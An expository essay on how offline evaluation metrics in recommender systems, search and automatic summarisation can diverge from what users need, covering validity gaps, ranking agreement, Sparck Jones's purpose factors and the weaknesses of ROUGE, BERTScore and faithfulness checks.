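# Optimising for the wrong task: when offline metrics do not match what a system is for

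## How offline metrics steer development

An offline metric is a score that developers compute for a system on stored data rather than during live use. Developers of recommender systems, which choose the films, products or posts that a website shows each visitor, compute these scores from records of past clicks and ratings. Developers of automatic summarisers compute them from documents that people have already summarised.

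Offline scores matter because developers use them to choose between versions of a system. They keep the version with the higher score, so over many rounds the system changes in whatever ways raise the score. This works well as long as a higher score means a more useful system. If the score goes up for something the intended user does not need, a team can raise it every week and end up with a system that does its job no better than before, or does it worse.

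### The development loop

The routine is easiest to follow in recommendation. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) illustrates it with a small table in which four users have rated some of five items. The researcher hides several of the known ratings, called held-out data, then trains a model on the rest and has it predict the hidden ones. The researcher compares the predictions with the hidden ratings and summarises the differences in one number, usually some measure of prediction accuracy.

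A development team repeats that test for each change it tries. It first chooses a dataset and a score. It then builds a variant of the current system, perhaps with a larger model or a different way of weighing old clicks against recent ones, and scores both on the same held-out data. If the variant scores higher, it replaces the current system, and the team starts on the next variant. Teams that work on summarisation follow the same process, but their stored data are articles, each paired with a reference summary written by a person. The usual score, ROUGE, counts the word sequences that the system's summary shares with the reference.

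The team chooses the dataset and the score at the start and keeps them fixed while it compares new variants of the system in each round. A mistake in the dataset or the score therefore affects every later decision.

Academic research follows much the same pattern. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers in the field behind search engines pick a baseline system and an evaluation protocol, then present a new method that beats the baseline, preferably on several datasets. They credit this practice with unequivocal improvement in search systems. They also note that leaderboards and journals favour winners, and that some methods win because the baseline was weak or by luck.

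### Why developers score systems offline

Developers do not have to work from stored data. *Exploring the Landscape of Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Bauer, Zangerle and Said, 2024) uses the field's customary division into offline experiments, which a computer runs without human subjects; user studies, in which participants carry out tasks a researcher sets; and online experiments, in which people pursue their own tasks on a real service. The usual online experiment is the A/B test, or live experiment, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of its system and compares the results.

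Live experiments are slow and expensive, mostly because the differences at stake are small. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), they take weeks and need millions of users to detect a small effect. By a textbook rule of thumb, detecting a difference *d* between two click rates near *p* takes about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² users in each group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference. If 5% of visitors click now and a new variant would raise that to 5.05%, each group needs about three million people. Halving the difference quadruples that number. During the experiment, everyone in the second group uses a variant that may be worse than the old one.

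User studies need far fewer people but cost more per person. In *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems*, Borst and Sobernig (2026) reviewed research on tools that suggest code to programmers. The costs they list include setting up the software and logging tools, and recruiting and paying participants. Findings from a few people doing a few tasks also may not generalise.

An offline test avoids nearly all of this. Once the data exist, a team can score many variants without recruiting anyone, repeat the test at any time, and keep the bad variants away from users. Researchers at different universities can also compare results by running the same test on the same file. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, give this comparability as one of the main reasons offline evaluation dominates academic work. Most academics have no live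 platform to experiment on, and a result from one company's platform is hard to reproduce on another's.

Companies that can run live experiments often use offline scores to narrow the candidates first, then test the few that remain on real users. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* describes this process as a funnel. The live experiment lets a company discover that users dislike a variant that scored well offline. But a variant that scored poorly offline never reaches users, so the company doesn't find out if they would have preferred it.

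### How much research stops at the offline score

Most published research on recommender systems stops at the first stage of evaluation, offline experiments. Jannach and Bauer reviewed 117 recommender systems papers from the 2018 and 2019 AAAI and IJCAI, two large AI conferences, and found that over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. The share was almost three in four even at RecSys, the specialist conference, which explicitly invites work on users.

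Those papers are now seven or eight years old. Newer counts are similar, though they cover narrower fields and so don't establish a clear trend. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveyed about fifty papers on recommendation lists that match the mix of, say, genres in the user's history. Of those papers, 88% included offline evaluation, 8% included user studies, and only one included a live experiment.

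Borst and Sobernig's review is larger, covering 405 papers from 2017 to 2024 that report 497 evaluations. Of these evaluations, 70.0% were offline, and another 17.3% were offline with some human contribution, such as people grading the generated code afterwards. User studies made up 11.1% and live evaluations 1.6%. The share of papers with neither a user study nor a live evaluation works out at about 84%, which is a fairer comparison with Jannach and Bauer's figure because some papers report two evaluations. Borst and Sobernig also estimate that the odds of a study using either method fell by 14.6% a year, while the number of papers rose sharply.

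Specialists in evaluation do only somewhat better. Bauer and colleagues looked at 57 papers from 2017 to 2022 about how to evaluate recommender systems. Of these, 38 used offline experiments, 12 used user studies and 6 used live experiments.

These are all counts of publications, so they leave out the live experiments that companies run but never publish. Still, common practice in published research affects which methods companies have to choose from, and peer review can keep researchers focused on improving algorithms. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) report that reviewers have objected to their own human-focused or evaluative papers because the work showed no algorithmic improvement.

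### Two gaps

How much harm this does depends on how well the offline score stands in for what people want from the system. The target is the result a system's makers want it to produce for its intended user, such as a correct decision. A proxy is a quantity they measure instead because it is easier to obtain. Validity is how well a metric measures the target that developers think it measures.

Thomas and colleagues draw the system on the left, the evaluation in the middle and the target on the right. The left-hand gap is the distance between the system and a perfect score on the evaluation. The right-hand gap is the distance between the evaluation and the target, which would remain even if the system scored perfectly.

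Suppose a system that summarises patient notes for doctors coming on shift scores 60 out of 100 against a set of reference summaries. Anyone can see that it is 40 points short of a perfect score. But if the people who wrote the references left out drug doses, a system that scored 100 would leave them out too, and the doctor would still have to search the notes. Nobody could detect this problem from the score, even if it later rose to 80.

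Something similar happened in the early rounds of the Web Track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Several teams tried using the hyperlinks between pages to improve their rankings, and concluded that links were at best no help and more likely harmful. In real web search, links are extremely helpful, so a developer who trusted the scores would have discarded one of the most useful signals available. Thomas and colleagues explain that the test's tasks and its criteria for a relevant page did not represent what people do on the web.

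Thomas and colleagues say that most papers assume the evaluation is correct and work on the left-hand gap. This is sensible as long as the evaluation is closer to the target than the system is. In the past it usually was, because evaluators had more time and information. A search engine has to answer in under a second from a few keywords, but an evaluation could take days and use human assessors who had a full description of the task.

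That advantage shrinks when the grader is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, because a developer can put the same model inside the system. Clarke and Dietz did this deliberately in 2024. They knew that a TREC track was using an LLM judge named UMBRELA, so they submitted a system that re-ranked its results using UMBRELA's own output, and it scored well. This narrowed the left-hand gap, but nobody could tell from the score whether a searcher would have found the results any better.

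### Judging the output, or judging what people do with it

In intrinsic evaluation, evaluators judge an output by its own properties, such as whether a summary reads fluently and covers the main points, or whether code passes its tests. In task-based (or extrinsic) evaluation, they judge an output by how well people do a task with it. For example, they might check whether a doctor reaches the right decision after reading a summary, or time a programmer who is fixing a fault with the help of a coding tool.

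This distinction only partly matches the one between offline and live testing. People who rate summaries for fluency are doing intrinsic evaluation. An A/B test that counts clicks involves real users, but the developer may still not learn what those users got done. Offline metrics, though, are nearly always intrinsic, because nobody is doing a task while the computer calculates them.

Good properties and good results for the user often go together, but Thomas and colleagues warn that either can occur without the other. Users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones.

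Borst and Sobernig's review examined the metrics in 92 papers whose main contribution was an evaluation. Of all the uses of a metric, 43.9% concerned the suggested code, 33.3% the developer and 3.1% the work process. The most common metric, with 15 uses, was BLEU, which counts the short sequences that the generated code shares with a reference solution. Task completion time had nine uses. Since evaluation received the most attention in these papers, metrics in the rest of the literature presumably concern the code even more often.

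### Comparing two rankings

To gauge the right-hand gap, researchers often rank the same systems twice, once by the easier metric and once by a more laborious method that they trust more, and check whether the rankings agree. Kendall's tau measures this agreement by comparing every possible pair of systems. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same system ahead, and disagrees otherwise. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

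Suppose an offline metric ranks four systems A, B, C, D, and a user study ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree only on B and C, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Each round of the development loop is a choice within one such pair, so it is useful to convert tau into the share of pairs on which the rankings agree. If there are no ties, that share is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.67 means the rankings agree on about five pairs in six, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as expected by chance.

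Thomas and colleagues point out two weaknesses of tau. It ignores how large a disagreement is, and it counts a swap at the bottom of the list as much as a swap at the top. If the users in the example had ranked the systems B, A, C, D, tau would still be 0.67, but a team following the offline metric would have released the wrong system.

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, used tau to test the ordinary hold-out routine. An ordinary log covers only a small part of what each user might have liked, so they looked for datasets in which some users had responded to far more items. In one, from the film recommendation site MovieLens, 51 members had judged a pool of films drawn from several algorithms' suggestions. The other, from the video app Kuaishou, held an almost complete record of how 1,411 users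 watched 3,327 short videos. The researchers ranked about a hundred model configurations by the ordinary routine, then again on the fuller data, and repeated the comparison for many offline test setups.

On the films, the highest tau was 0.43, which means agreement on roughly seven pairs in ten. On the videos, tau was negative under every set-up, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. Anyone who took two of the video configurations at random and kept the one with the higher offline score would have kept the worse one more often than not, as measured on the fuller data.

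The video result may be partly due to the particular experiment. The Kuaishou records do not follow time order, and some of the models treated the proportion of a video a person watched as a rating. Parajuli and colleagues did not separate these causes. The fuller data are also stored data, so the comparison covers only part of the right-hand gap. They note that even a perfect offline evaluation might miss the effects of the interface, the way recommendations change later behaviour, and whether users remain satisfied in the long term.

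## What a system is for, and what counts as the wrong task

Whether a metric is valid depends on the target, and the target depends on who will use the system's output, in what situation and for what purpose. The summariser of patient notes could serve a doctor coming on shift, who needs the current drug doses and anything that changed overnight, or a billing clerk, who needs procedures and dates. A metric that rewards drug doses suits a team building for the doctor but misleads a team building for the clerk, even when the notes and the score are the same.

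### Input, purpose and output

In *Automatic summarising*, Karen Sparck Jones (1998) sorted the factors that shape a summary into three groups. Input factors describe the source text, purpose factors describe what people want the summary for, and output factors describe the summary itself. A summariser takes the input as given and has to produce an output that satisfies the purpose. Developers therefore have to work out a summary's length, layout and style from the source text and the purpose, rather than from general principles.

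Sparck Jones divided purpose into situation, audience and use:

- **Situation** is the setting in which people will use the summary. It is "tied" if the developer knows in advance who will use it, what for and when, as when a company summarises product descriptions for its own marketing department's next sales drive. It is "floating" if the developer doesn't know, as with a journal of technical abstracts.
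- **Audience** is the class of reader, including what they know about the subject and how well they read the language. Lawyers who read a professional abstract journal are a fairly specific audience. The readers of a mass-market magazine are not.
- **Use** is what the reader does with the summary. It may help them find the source text, preview it, do without it, or remember it after reading. It may also prompt them to go and read it.

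Sparck Jones thought purpose the most important of the three groups, and noted that developers often left it unstated. She argued that no general-purpose summary exists, though many developers assumed that a summary is simply a shorter version of the source and that one good summary would suit everybody. Even someone who simply shortens a text is assuming that the summary's readers know as much about the subject as the readers of the original. That assumption usually holds for the abstract of a research paper, but not for a technical financial report that a newspaper condenses for the public.

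One of her smaller examples is a company's progress report, arranged task by task and full of departmental acronyms. A summariser could keep that order or group the tasks into finished and unfinished, and it could keep the acronyms or spell them out. A member of the department might know every acronym and prefer the original order, while a director deciding where to send extra staff would want the unfinished tasks first, in plain words. A developer who has only the report can't tell which summary is better.

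### Book reviews for librarians

Sparck Jones worked through one case in more detail, a library service that mails public librarians news of recent books and summaries of reviews from literary weeklies to help them decide what to buy. The table applies most of her factors to this case.

| Factor | What it covers | In the librarians' case |
|---|---|---|
| Input: form | Structure, length, language and genre of the source | Running literary prose of varying length |
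| Input: unit | One source or several | One review at a time |
| Purpose: situation | Tied or floating | Floating, since the service doesn't know the individual readers or what else they will consult |
| Purpose: audience | Specific or broad | Broad, though all have a general and professional education |
| Purpose: use | What the reader does with the summary | Decides without the full review, which may be hard to get |
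| Output: material | All the important content, or only some kinds | All of it |
| Output: format | Running text or text under headings | Running text below the book's bibliographic details |
| Output: style | For example, giving the source's content, or only indicating its topics | Indicates which aspects of the book the reviewer discussed, and the reviewer's attitude |

She then described several ways to test the summaries. The easiest is to check that each one includes the required administrative information, and a computer could do most of this offline. The check is useful, but a summary could pass it without saying anything helpful about the book.

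A more direct test is whether librarians can decide from the summary whether to buy the book. Researchers could simply record the decisions. If a librarian can't decide, the problem may be the review rather than the summary. More seriously, a librarian can make a confident decision from a misleading summary.

For that reason, Sparck Jones thought that only a comparison of decisions could properly establish a summary's quality. A summary succeeds if librarians who read it decide as they would have after reading the full review. This comparison is much harder to run because a librarian who has already decided about a book can't decide again with a fresh mind. Researchers would need independent decisions, and enough of them to even out other influences such as price.

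The rate at which librarians make the same decision from a summary as from the full review could mislead. Suppose librarians who read the full reviews buy one book in ten. A summariser that made every book sound dull would lead to no purchases, but would still match 90% of the decisions. It would fail on every book that the full review would have persuaded a librarian to buy. Researchers would have to count missed purchases and mistaken purchases separately.

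### What students wanted from summaries

Developers can ask intended users about their purposes. Ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, turned Sparck Jones's factors into a questionnaire, which 82 students at Dutch universities completed. Each student recalled a recent study activity in which a ready-made summary had helped or, if they had not used one, imagined a case where it would have helped. They then answered questions about the source material, what the summary was for and what it looked like.

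Research matched some of what the students wanted. Most students described written summaries that covered most of their written source material, and most systems aimed to produce such summaries. But researchers mainly worked with news and Wikipedia articles, often ignored headings and other structure in the source, and produced plain running text. The students' sources varied much more in length and number and usually had a lot of structure. The vast majority of students also described summaries with structure of their own, such as headings, diagrams or special formatting. Most expected the reader to already know the subject well, which calls for a different level of detail from a brief overview of a news story.

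The students also used one summary for several things. Those who remembered a real summary ticked an average of 2.57 uses, and those who imagined one ticked 3.33. Students who remembered a summary mostly described one that reported the content of the source, as most automatic summaries do. Those who imagined a summary were more likely to choose one that criticised the source or compared several sources. This could mean that people want kinds of summary they have never been given, but only about 14 students imagined one.

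When ter Hoeve and colleagues asked how to improve the remembered summaries, 86.9% of that group had suggestions. Several wanted tables and figures, more examples, or more emphasis on the parts they found difficult. Chatbots now add all of these on request, which systems were less able to do in 2020. A developer still has to decide whether the score should reward these additions.

The survey covers students in one country and records what they believed helped them rather than what they learned. A few students did not find ready-made summaries useful, partly because writing their own helped them study. Ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest evaluating usefulness by asking people to imagine a specific task, such as preparing for an exam without reading a chapter, and to say which of two summaries would be more useful for it.

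### What recommenders are for

Research on recommender systems usually assumes that they have one purpose, to help users find items they will like. *Recommendations with a Purpose* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2016) lists ten purposes that a recommender can serve for its users and another nine for the company that runs it.

Suppose a shopper is looking at a camera on a retailer's website. If the recommender's purpose is to show alternatives, it should list other cameras. If its purpose is to show accessories, it should list memory cards and cases. It could also remind the shopper of a lens they looked at last week, help them explore by showing one camera of each main type, or notify them when a new model comes out. Notifying them requires choosing the right moment as well as the right product.

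A good list for one of these purposes can be useless for another. Someone who has just settled on a camera doesn't need to see five more. Jannach and Bauer make this point about the "customers who bought" lists on Amazon. A buyer who looks at the same product several times over a few days may benefit most from alternatives at first, then from a few very similar options, and later from accessories.

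To connect these purposes with metrics, Jannach and Adomavicius propose working through four levels in order: the overall goal, the purpose of the recommender, the task for the algorithm and the metric. In their example, a music service wants more revenue from loyal customers. The recommender's purpose is to keep subscribers renewing, and it can do this by helping them discover artists. The algorithm's task is then to find artists that a listener probably doesn't know but would like. Suitable metrics would cover taste, novelty and the number of renewals in a live experiment. A team that measured only how well recommendations matched a listener's taste could end up with a system that suggests artists the listener already plays.

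Purposes can also conflict. Jannach and Bauer describe a hotel booking website. The guest wants an acceptable price near the city centre. The hotel chain wants the site to recommend its hotels, especially those with empty rooms, even when they aren't a perfect match. The company running the site earns a percentage of each booking, so it is tempted to promote hotels that pay a higher commission, but it also wants guests and hotels to come back.

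In an invented example, hotel A is central, costs €120 and pays 10% commission, and the guest has a 30% chance of booking it if it appears first. Hotel B is further out, costs €130 and pays 20%, and the guest has a 20% chance of booking it if it appears first. The website can expect to earn €3.60 by putting A first and €5.20 by putting B first. B scores higher on a metric based on commission, while A scores higher on one based on how well the hotel suits the guest.

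Whether either metric is wrong depends on what the company intends the recommender to do. Commission is the wrong measure if the recommender is meant to serve guests, but the right one if it is meant to raise this month's income. In the second case, a guest who objects is objecting to the company's aim rather than its choice of metric. The company may have reason to object to that aim too. Jannach and Adomavicius warn that shoppers may mistake profitable recommendations for the most relevant ones, keep making poor purchases and become dissatisfied in the long run.

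### The wrong task and other failures

A metric measures the wrong task if it rewards outputs that don't serve the system's purpose, and would still do so with precise measurement, representative data and honest developers. These conditions exclude failures caused by noise, poor data or gaming.

A noisy metric may measure the right thing, but chance affects the result too much. For example, a recommender's score can depend on its random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Said and colleagues point out that most studies still report a single run, and that differences in seeds and other default settings sometimes change the score by more than the claimed improvement.

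When the data are unrepresentative, the developer tests a sensible question on the wrong sample. Said and colleagues note that most recommender papers use only one or two standard datasets, often film ratings from MovieLens or product reviews from Amazon. The best system for predicting which films people like may not be the best at predicting which news stories they want to read.

Gaming a score means exploiting how it works in order to raise it, as Clarke and Dietz did with the LLM judge at TREC. Thomas and colleagues report that Clarke and Dietz are among several researchers who have urged caution about LLM judges.

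Developers can address other problems with a metric by averaging over more runs, collecting broader data, or keeping the details of the judge secret. None of this helps if the metric scores the wrong task. More runs and more data would only make developers more confident in a ranking that doesn't matter to the user.

### Why hyperlinks looked useless at TREC

It isn't always obvious which kind of failure has occurred. In the early years of the TREC Web Track, the organisers needed several rounds of tests to find out why hyperlinks seemed not to help web search.

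For the Small Web Task in 1999, research groups submitted 44 sets of search results, 20 of which made some use of links. Hawking and Craswell (2004), in *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks*, report that adding links mostly made very little difference. The differences were usually for the worse, including all of the few large ones. The task came from an older TREC test in which a system had to find as many documents as possible with information on a topic. Assessors judged whether each page was relevant from its text alone.

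The organisers suggested two explanations in *Proceedings* (1999), published by NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC. The collection may have had too few links between different web servers, which would make the data unrepresentative. Or links might help with other types of query or other ways of judging pages, which would mean that the test had the wrong task.

The organisers changed the data first. For 2000, they used a new collection, WT10g, selected to include a high proportion of links between servers. This time 27 of 105 submissions used links. The gains were again inconsistent and very small at best, so a shortage of links was probably not the main problem.

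At a meeting in April 2000, a panel of experts from search companies, including Larry Page of Google, criticised the task itself. They argued that most people who search the Web are not looking for a range of relevant documents. Hawking and Craswell give the example of someone who searches for "space exploration". That person would probably value NASA's home page above a news article about a probe to Jupiter. An assessor who judged each page by its text alone would have no reason to prefer the home page.

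In 2001 the organisers kept the WT10g collection but added a task in which the system had to find the home page of whatever the query named. Links were very useful for this task, especially their anchor text, the clickable words on other pages that lead to a given page. If hundreds of sites use the word "NASA" to link to a page, it is probably NASA's home page, even if it has little text of its own. The form of the web address also helped a great deal. Simple counts of incoming links and PageRank, Google's method for scoring pages by the links to them, were less successful.

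Groups could still get top results on the older topic task that year without using links. Both tasks used the same collection, so the task can explain the difference but the pages can't. The results of comparisons with commercial search engines also depended on the task. TREC systems did significantly better than the commercial engines at finding documents on a topic, but another study found the commercial engines far better at finding home pages.

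The 1999 result was correct for someone who wants every document on a topic, such as an analyst compiling a report. For that task, links added little on these collections. The mistake was applying the result to people who wanted something else.

### Qualities that every user needs

Some qualities seem to matter whatever a system is for. Nobody wants a summary full of false statements or garbled sentences, so developers might be able to score accuracy and fluency without asking who the reader is.

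In her review *Automatic summarising*, Spärck Jones (2007) answers this objection for fluency. She argues that text quality only appears independent of purpose. Developers want well-formed sentences because of what readers will do with them, even if many different uses share that need. Some uses don't share it. For example, a person skimming search results may do just as well with a list of phrases.

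She therefore replaced the simple division between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation with four grades. Checking text quality is "semi-purpose" evaluation. Comparing a summary with a human reference, or checking whether it answers questions about the source, is "quasi-purpose", because someone has to choose the references or questions with a reader in mind. "Pseudo-purpose" evaluation approximates the real use, and "full-purpose" evaluation measures results in the real setting. For a service that sends alerts to drivers, a questionnaire for drivers would be pseudo-purpose, while comparing police accident data from before and after the service began would be full-purpose.

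This answer works less well for factual accuracy. Probably no reader is better off with a false statement, so a developer can sensibly check for errors before learning anything about the audience. But accuracy doesn't determine which of two accurate summaries is better. One summary of a patient's notes might correctly report the family history and leave out the drug doses, while another does the opposite. How much an error matters also depends on the use. A wrong dose could lead a doctor to harm the patient, but may make no difference to the clerk's bill.

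Accuracy works best as a minimum standard. Developers can use it to reject bad systems, but to choose among the rest they need to know what the system is for. The same goes for fluency, which Spärck Jones describes as too weak a test to tell systems apart.

### When designers don't know the use

A more practical objection is that designers often can't know how people will use their system. Spärck Jones largely accepted this. She wrote in 1998 that people make summaries for future use, so even a careful analysis can't determine the exact form of the output. In 2007 she added that the designers of web search engines, for example, may have no way to learn what their users are trying to do.

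She replied that partial knowledge still narrows the choices. The library service knows that its readers are librarians who have to decide whether to buy a book, often without access to the review, though it doesn't know them individually or what else they will consult. That is enough to rule out a summary that omits the reviewer's opinion and to design a test based on purchasing decisions.

Designers sometimes know what a system will be used for but don't test how well it serves that use. Spärck Jones cites a system by Moens and Dumortier that summarised magazine articles to encourage people to buy them. A proper evaluation would have checked whether sales rose. Instead, the publisher informally compared the new summaries with those from its existing system, liked the new ones and installed the new system.

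The reply is less convincing for a chatbot that summarises anything for anyone. Spärck Jones herself doubted that researchers could match types of method to types of purpose, because individual purposes vary so much. A chatbot can at least take the purpose from the user's request, and there is early evidence that this helps. Spärck Jones reports a 1998 study by Tombros and colleagues in which summaries based on a searcher's query worked better than generic ones for judging whether a document was relevant.

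That helps the system, but to compute an offline score, a developer still has to choose which requests to include and what counts as a good response to each. The score isn't neutral even when the purpose is unstated, because the people who wrote the reference summaries had to decide what to include. A developer who can't name one purpose can choose several common ones and score the system on each separately, since a single average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

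## What summary scores reward

To score a summary offline, a developer has to reduce summary quality to something a computer can calculate. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, rewards words shared with a reference summary, whether or not those words matter to the reader.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-*N* compares sequences of *N* consecutive words, known as *N*-grams. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs. The program lists every *N*-gram in the reference and in the system's summary, and counts how often each occurs. For each *N*-gram that appears in both texts, it takes the smaller of the two counts, so a system can't gain by repeating a word. Adding up these smaller counts gives the number of matches, and from that the program calculates two fractions:

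- recall = matches ÷ number of *N*-grams in the reference
- precision = matches ÷ number of *N*-grams in the system's summary

A long summary tends to have high recall because it has more chances to match, while a short one tends to have high precision. Researchers often combine the two fractions as F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and usually multiply the result by 100.

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the summary.

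The table shows how three summaries score against an example reference, "the trial found no benefit for patients over 70". The reference and the summaries all have nine words, so each summary's recall, precision and F1 are equal.

| Summary | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the trial found a benefit for patients over 70" | No | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
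| "people older than 70 did not gain from treatment" | Yes | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0/8 = 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| "the trial found no benefit for people over 70" | Yes | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

A doctor deciding whether to treat a 75-year-old needs to know whether the treatment works at that age. The false summary gives the wrong answer but scores 0.89 because it shares phrases such as "the trial found" and "for patients over 70" with the reference. Those phrases don't help the doctor when "no" has been changed to "a". The true summary that begins "people older than 70" scores 0.11 because "70" is the only word it shares with the reference.

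ROUGE-1 gives "no" the same weight as "the". Replacing "patients" with "people" is harmless, but it lowers all three versions of the score exactly as much as reversing the finding does.

More references help a little. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) uses older news collections with four references for each set of articles. Suppose the trial had a second reference, "people over 70 did not gain from the treatment". The true paraphrase shares seven of its nine words, so its best match rises from 0.11 to 0.78. The false summary still scores higher, with 0.89 against the original reference. CNN/DailyMail, the news collection researchers have used most since then, has only one reference per article.

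### Matching similar words

BERTScore was designed to credit paraphrase. It uses a language model to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. "Gain" can match "benefit", and "older" can match "over", so the true paraphrase should score much better than it did on ROUGE.

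The false summary should still score very well, though. Eight of its nine words match words in the reference almost perfectly, and one poor match lowers the average only slightly. Like ROUGE, BERTScore depends on the reference, so it can't reward anything useful that the reference leaves out.

BERTScore can seem more or less accurate depending on whose ratings researchers compare it with. *Towards Human-Free Automatic Quality Evaluation of German Summarization* (Iskender, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2021) used 50 summaries of posts from Deutsche Telekom's customer forum. Two language experts and a group of crowd workers rated how much of each post's information the summary kept. BERTScore and ROUGE-2 had no significant correlation with the experts' ratings. BERTScore correlated much more strongly with the crowd's ratings, and ROUGE-1 more strongly still. With only 50 summaries, the study could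 easily have missed a weak correlation with the experts' ratings.

### Poor references

A score based on a reference is only as good as the reference. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of references to train their systems, so they took whatever summary-like text news websites already had. For CNN/DailyMail, they used the bullet points published alongside each article. For XSum, a collection of BBC stories, they removed each story's first sentence and used it as the reference summary of the rest.

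*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found that readers preferred summaries that scored poorly against these references. The study compared three systems. BRIO was trained on the references in each collection and had the best published scores. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarisation on some of these collections. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, was only instructed to summarise the article in a given number of sentences.

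The researchers collected 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, and recruited 60 people for each set. Three people judged each article, picking the best and worst of three summaries based on what they would want to see while browsing the web. The researchers also calculated ROUGE for the same systems on 500 articles from each of the older collections.

| System | Chosen as best, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Chosen as best, BBC | ROUGE-L, BBC |
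|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in the reverse of the readers' order, and BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 last. A team that chose by either score would have rejected GPT-3, the system that most readers liked best.

Much of the ROUGE gap came from patterns that BRIO had learned from the references. CNN's bullet points draw heavily on the opening of the article, and so did BRIO's summaries. GPT-3's summaries covered more of the article with fewer specific details, and their ROUGE scores were lower than those reported for a program that just copies the first three sentences. On the BBC stories, BRIO had learned to generate an opening sentence that was missing from its input. When it received a complete article, it produced very poor output about 30%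 of the time, such as a photo credit instead of a summary. Goyal and colleagues repaired or replaced these summaries before readers saw them, which gave BRIO an advantage in the comparison.

T0's results also suggest that the scores rewarded familiarity with the references. T0 outscored GPT-3 on ROUGE for three of the four collections in the study. The exception was Newsroom, the only one T0 had not trained on.

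The readers often disagreed. The three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one preferred the less popular system for more than 60%. GPT-3's summaries were also longer, averaging about 68 words on CNN against BRIO's 58, which may have helped it. The readers only stated a preference, which is weaker evidence than an experiment in which they have to use the summary for a task.

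These systems are all outdated, but the result is still a useful warning for a team switching to a new kind of system, because a reference-based score can penalise the new system for not imitating the old data.

### Checking the summary against its source

Faithfulness checks compare a summary with its source document, so they don't need a reference summary. In a question-answering check, a program writes questions about the summary, answers them once from the summary and once from the source, and compares the answers. An entailment check uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. This model should reject "the trial found a benefit for patients over 70" because the article contradicts it.

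But "the trial enrolled patients over 70" would pass both kinds of check without helping the doctor decide whether to prescribe the treatment.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) identified another, less obvious weakness of the checks in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*. They used two entailment checks, FactCC and DAE, to score summaries from 16 systems. People had already rated these summaries for faithfulness. They also calculated each summary's density, the average length of the passages it had copied from its article, which can be measured without understanding the text.

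FactCC and DAE both correlated more strongly with density, a measure of copying, than with human ratings of faithfulness. FactCC's correlations were 0.59 and 0.36, and DAE's were 0.76 and 0.38. Copying is a reasonable clue to faithfulness, since a sentence lifted from the article is unlikely to contradict it. Density alone ranked 81% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human raters, slightly better than DAE at 80% and FactCC at 79%.

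Copying stops being a useful clue when every system writes in its own words. Durmus and colleagues separately tested the systems that copied little but had faithfulness ratings above 4.5 out of 5, which included the best systems of the time. Density ranked only 40% of pairs in this group correctly and both checks managed 38%, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then trained a new check to rely less on density. It ranked 59% of these pairs and 85% of all pairs correctly, so part of the problem was fixable.

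Automatic checks that work well on news summaries may not work on other kinds of text. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) describes a study by Ramprasad and colleagues in which the checks' correlations with human ratings were 0.45 to 0.59 on news, but only −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. One likely reason is that question-answering checks often build their questions around names of people, places and organisations, while a medical reader is more likely to ask about doses and outcomes.

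Checks that rely on the source alone can also penalise useful additions. A journalist who writes up a scientific paper may explain a technical term that the paper leaves undefined, and without that explanation the summary may be of little use to a general reader. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the science news collection, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the check used only the source. Their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge, because much of the added material was true.

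### Ratings by people

Researchers usually judge an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings, but those ratings often don't measure what the reader needs.

SummEval, a widely used set of ratings, covers 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* that, unlike the experts, the crowd workers barely distinguished between the four qualities. On fluency, the crowd workers disagreed with the experts more than would be expected by chance.

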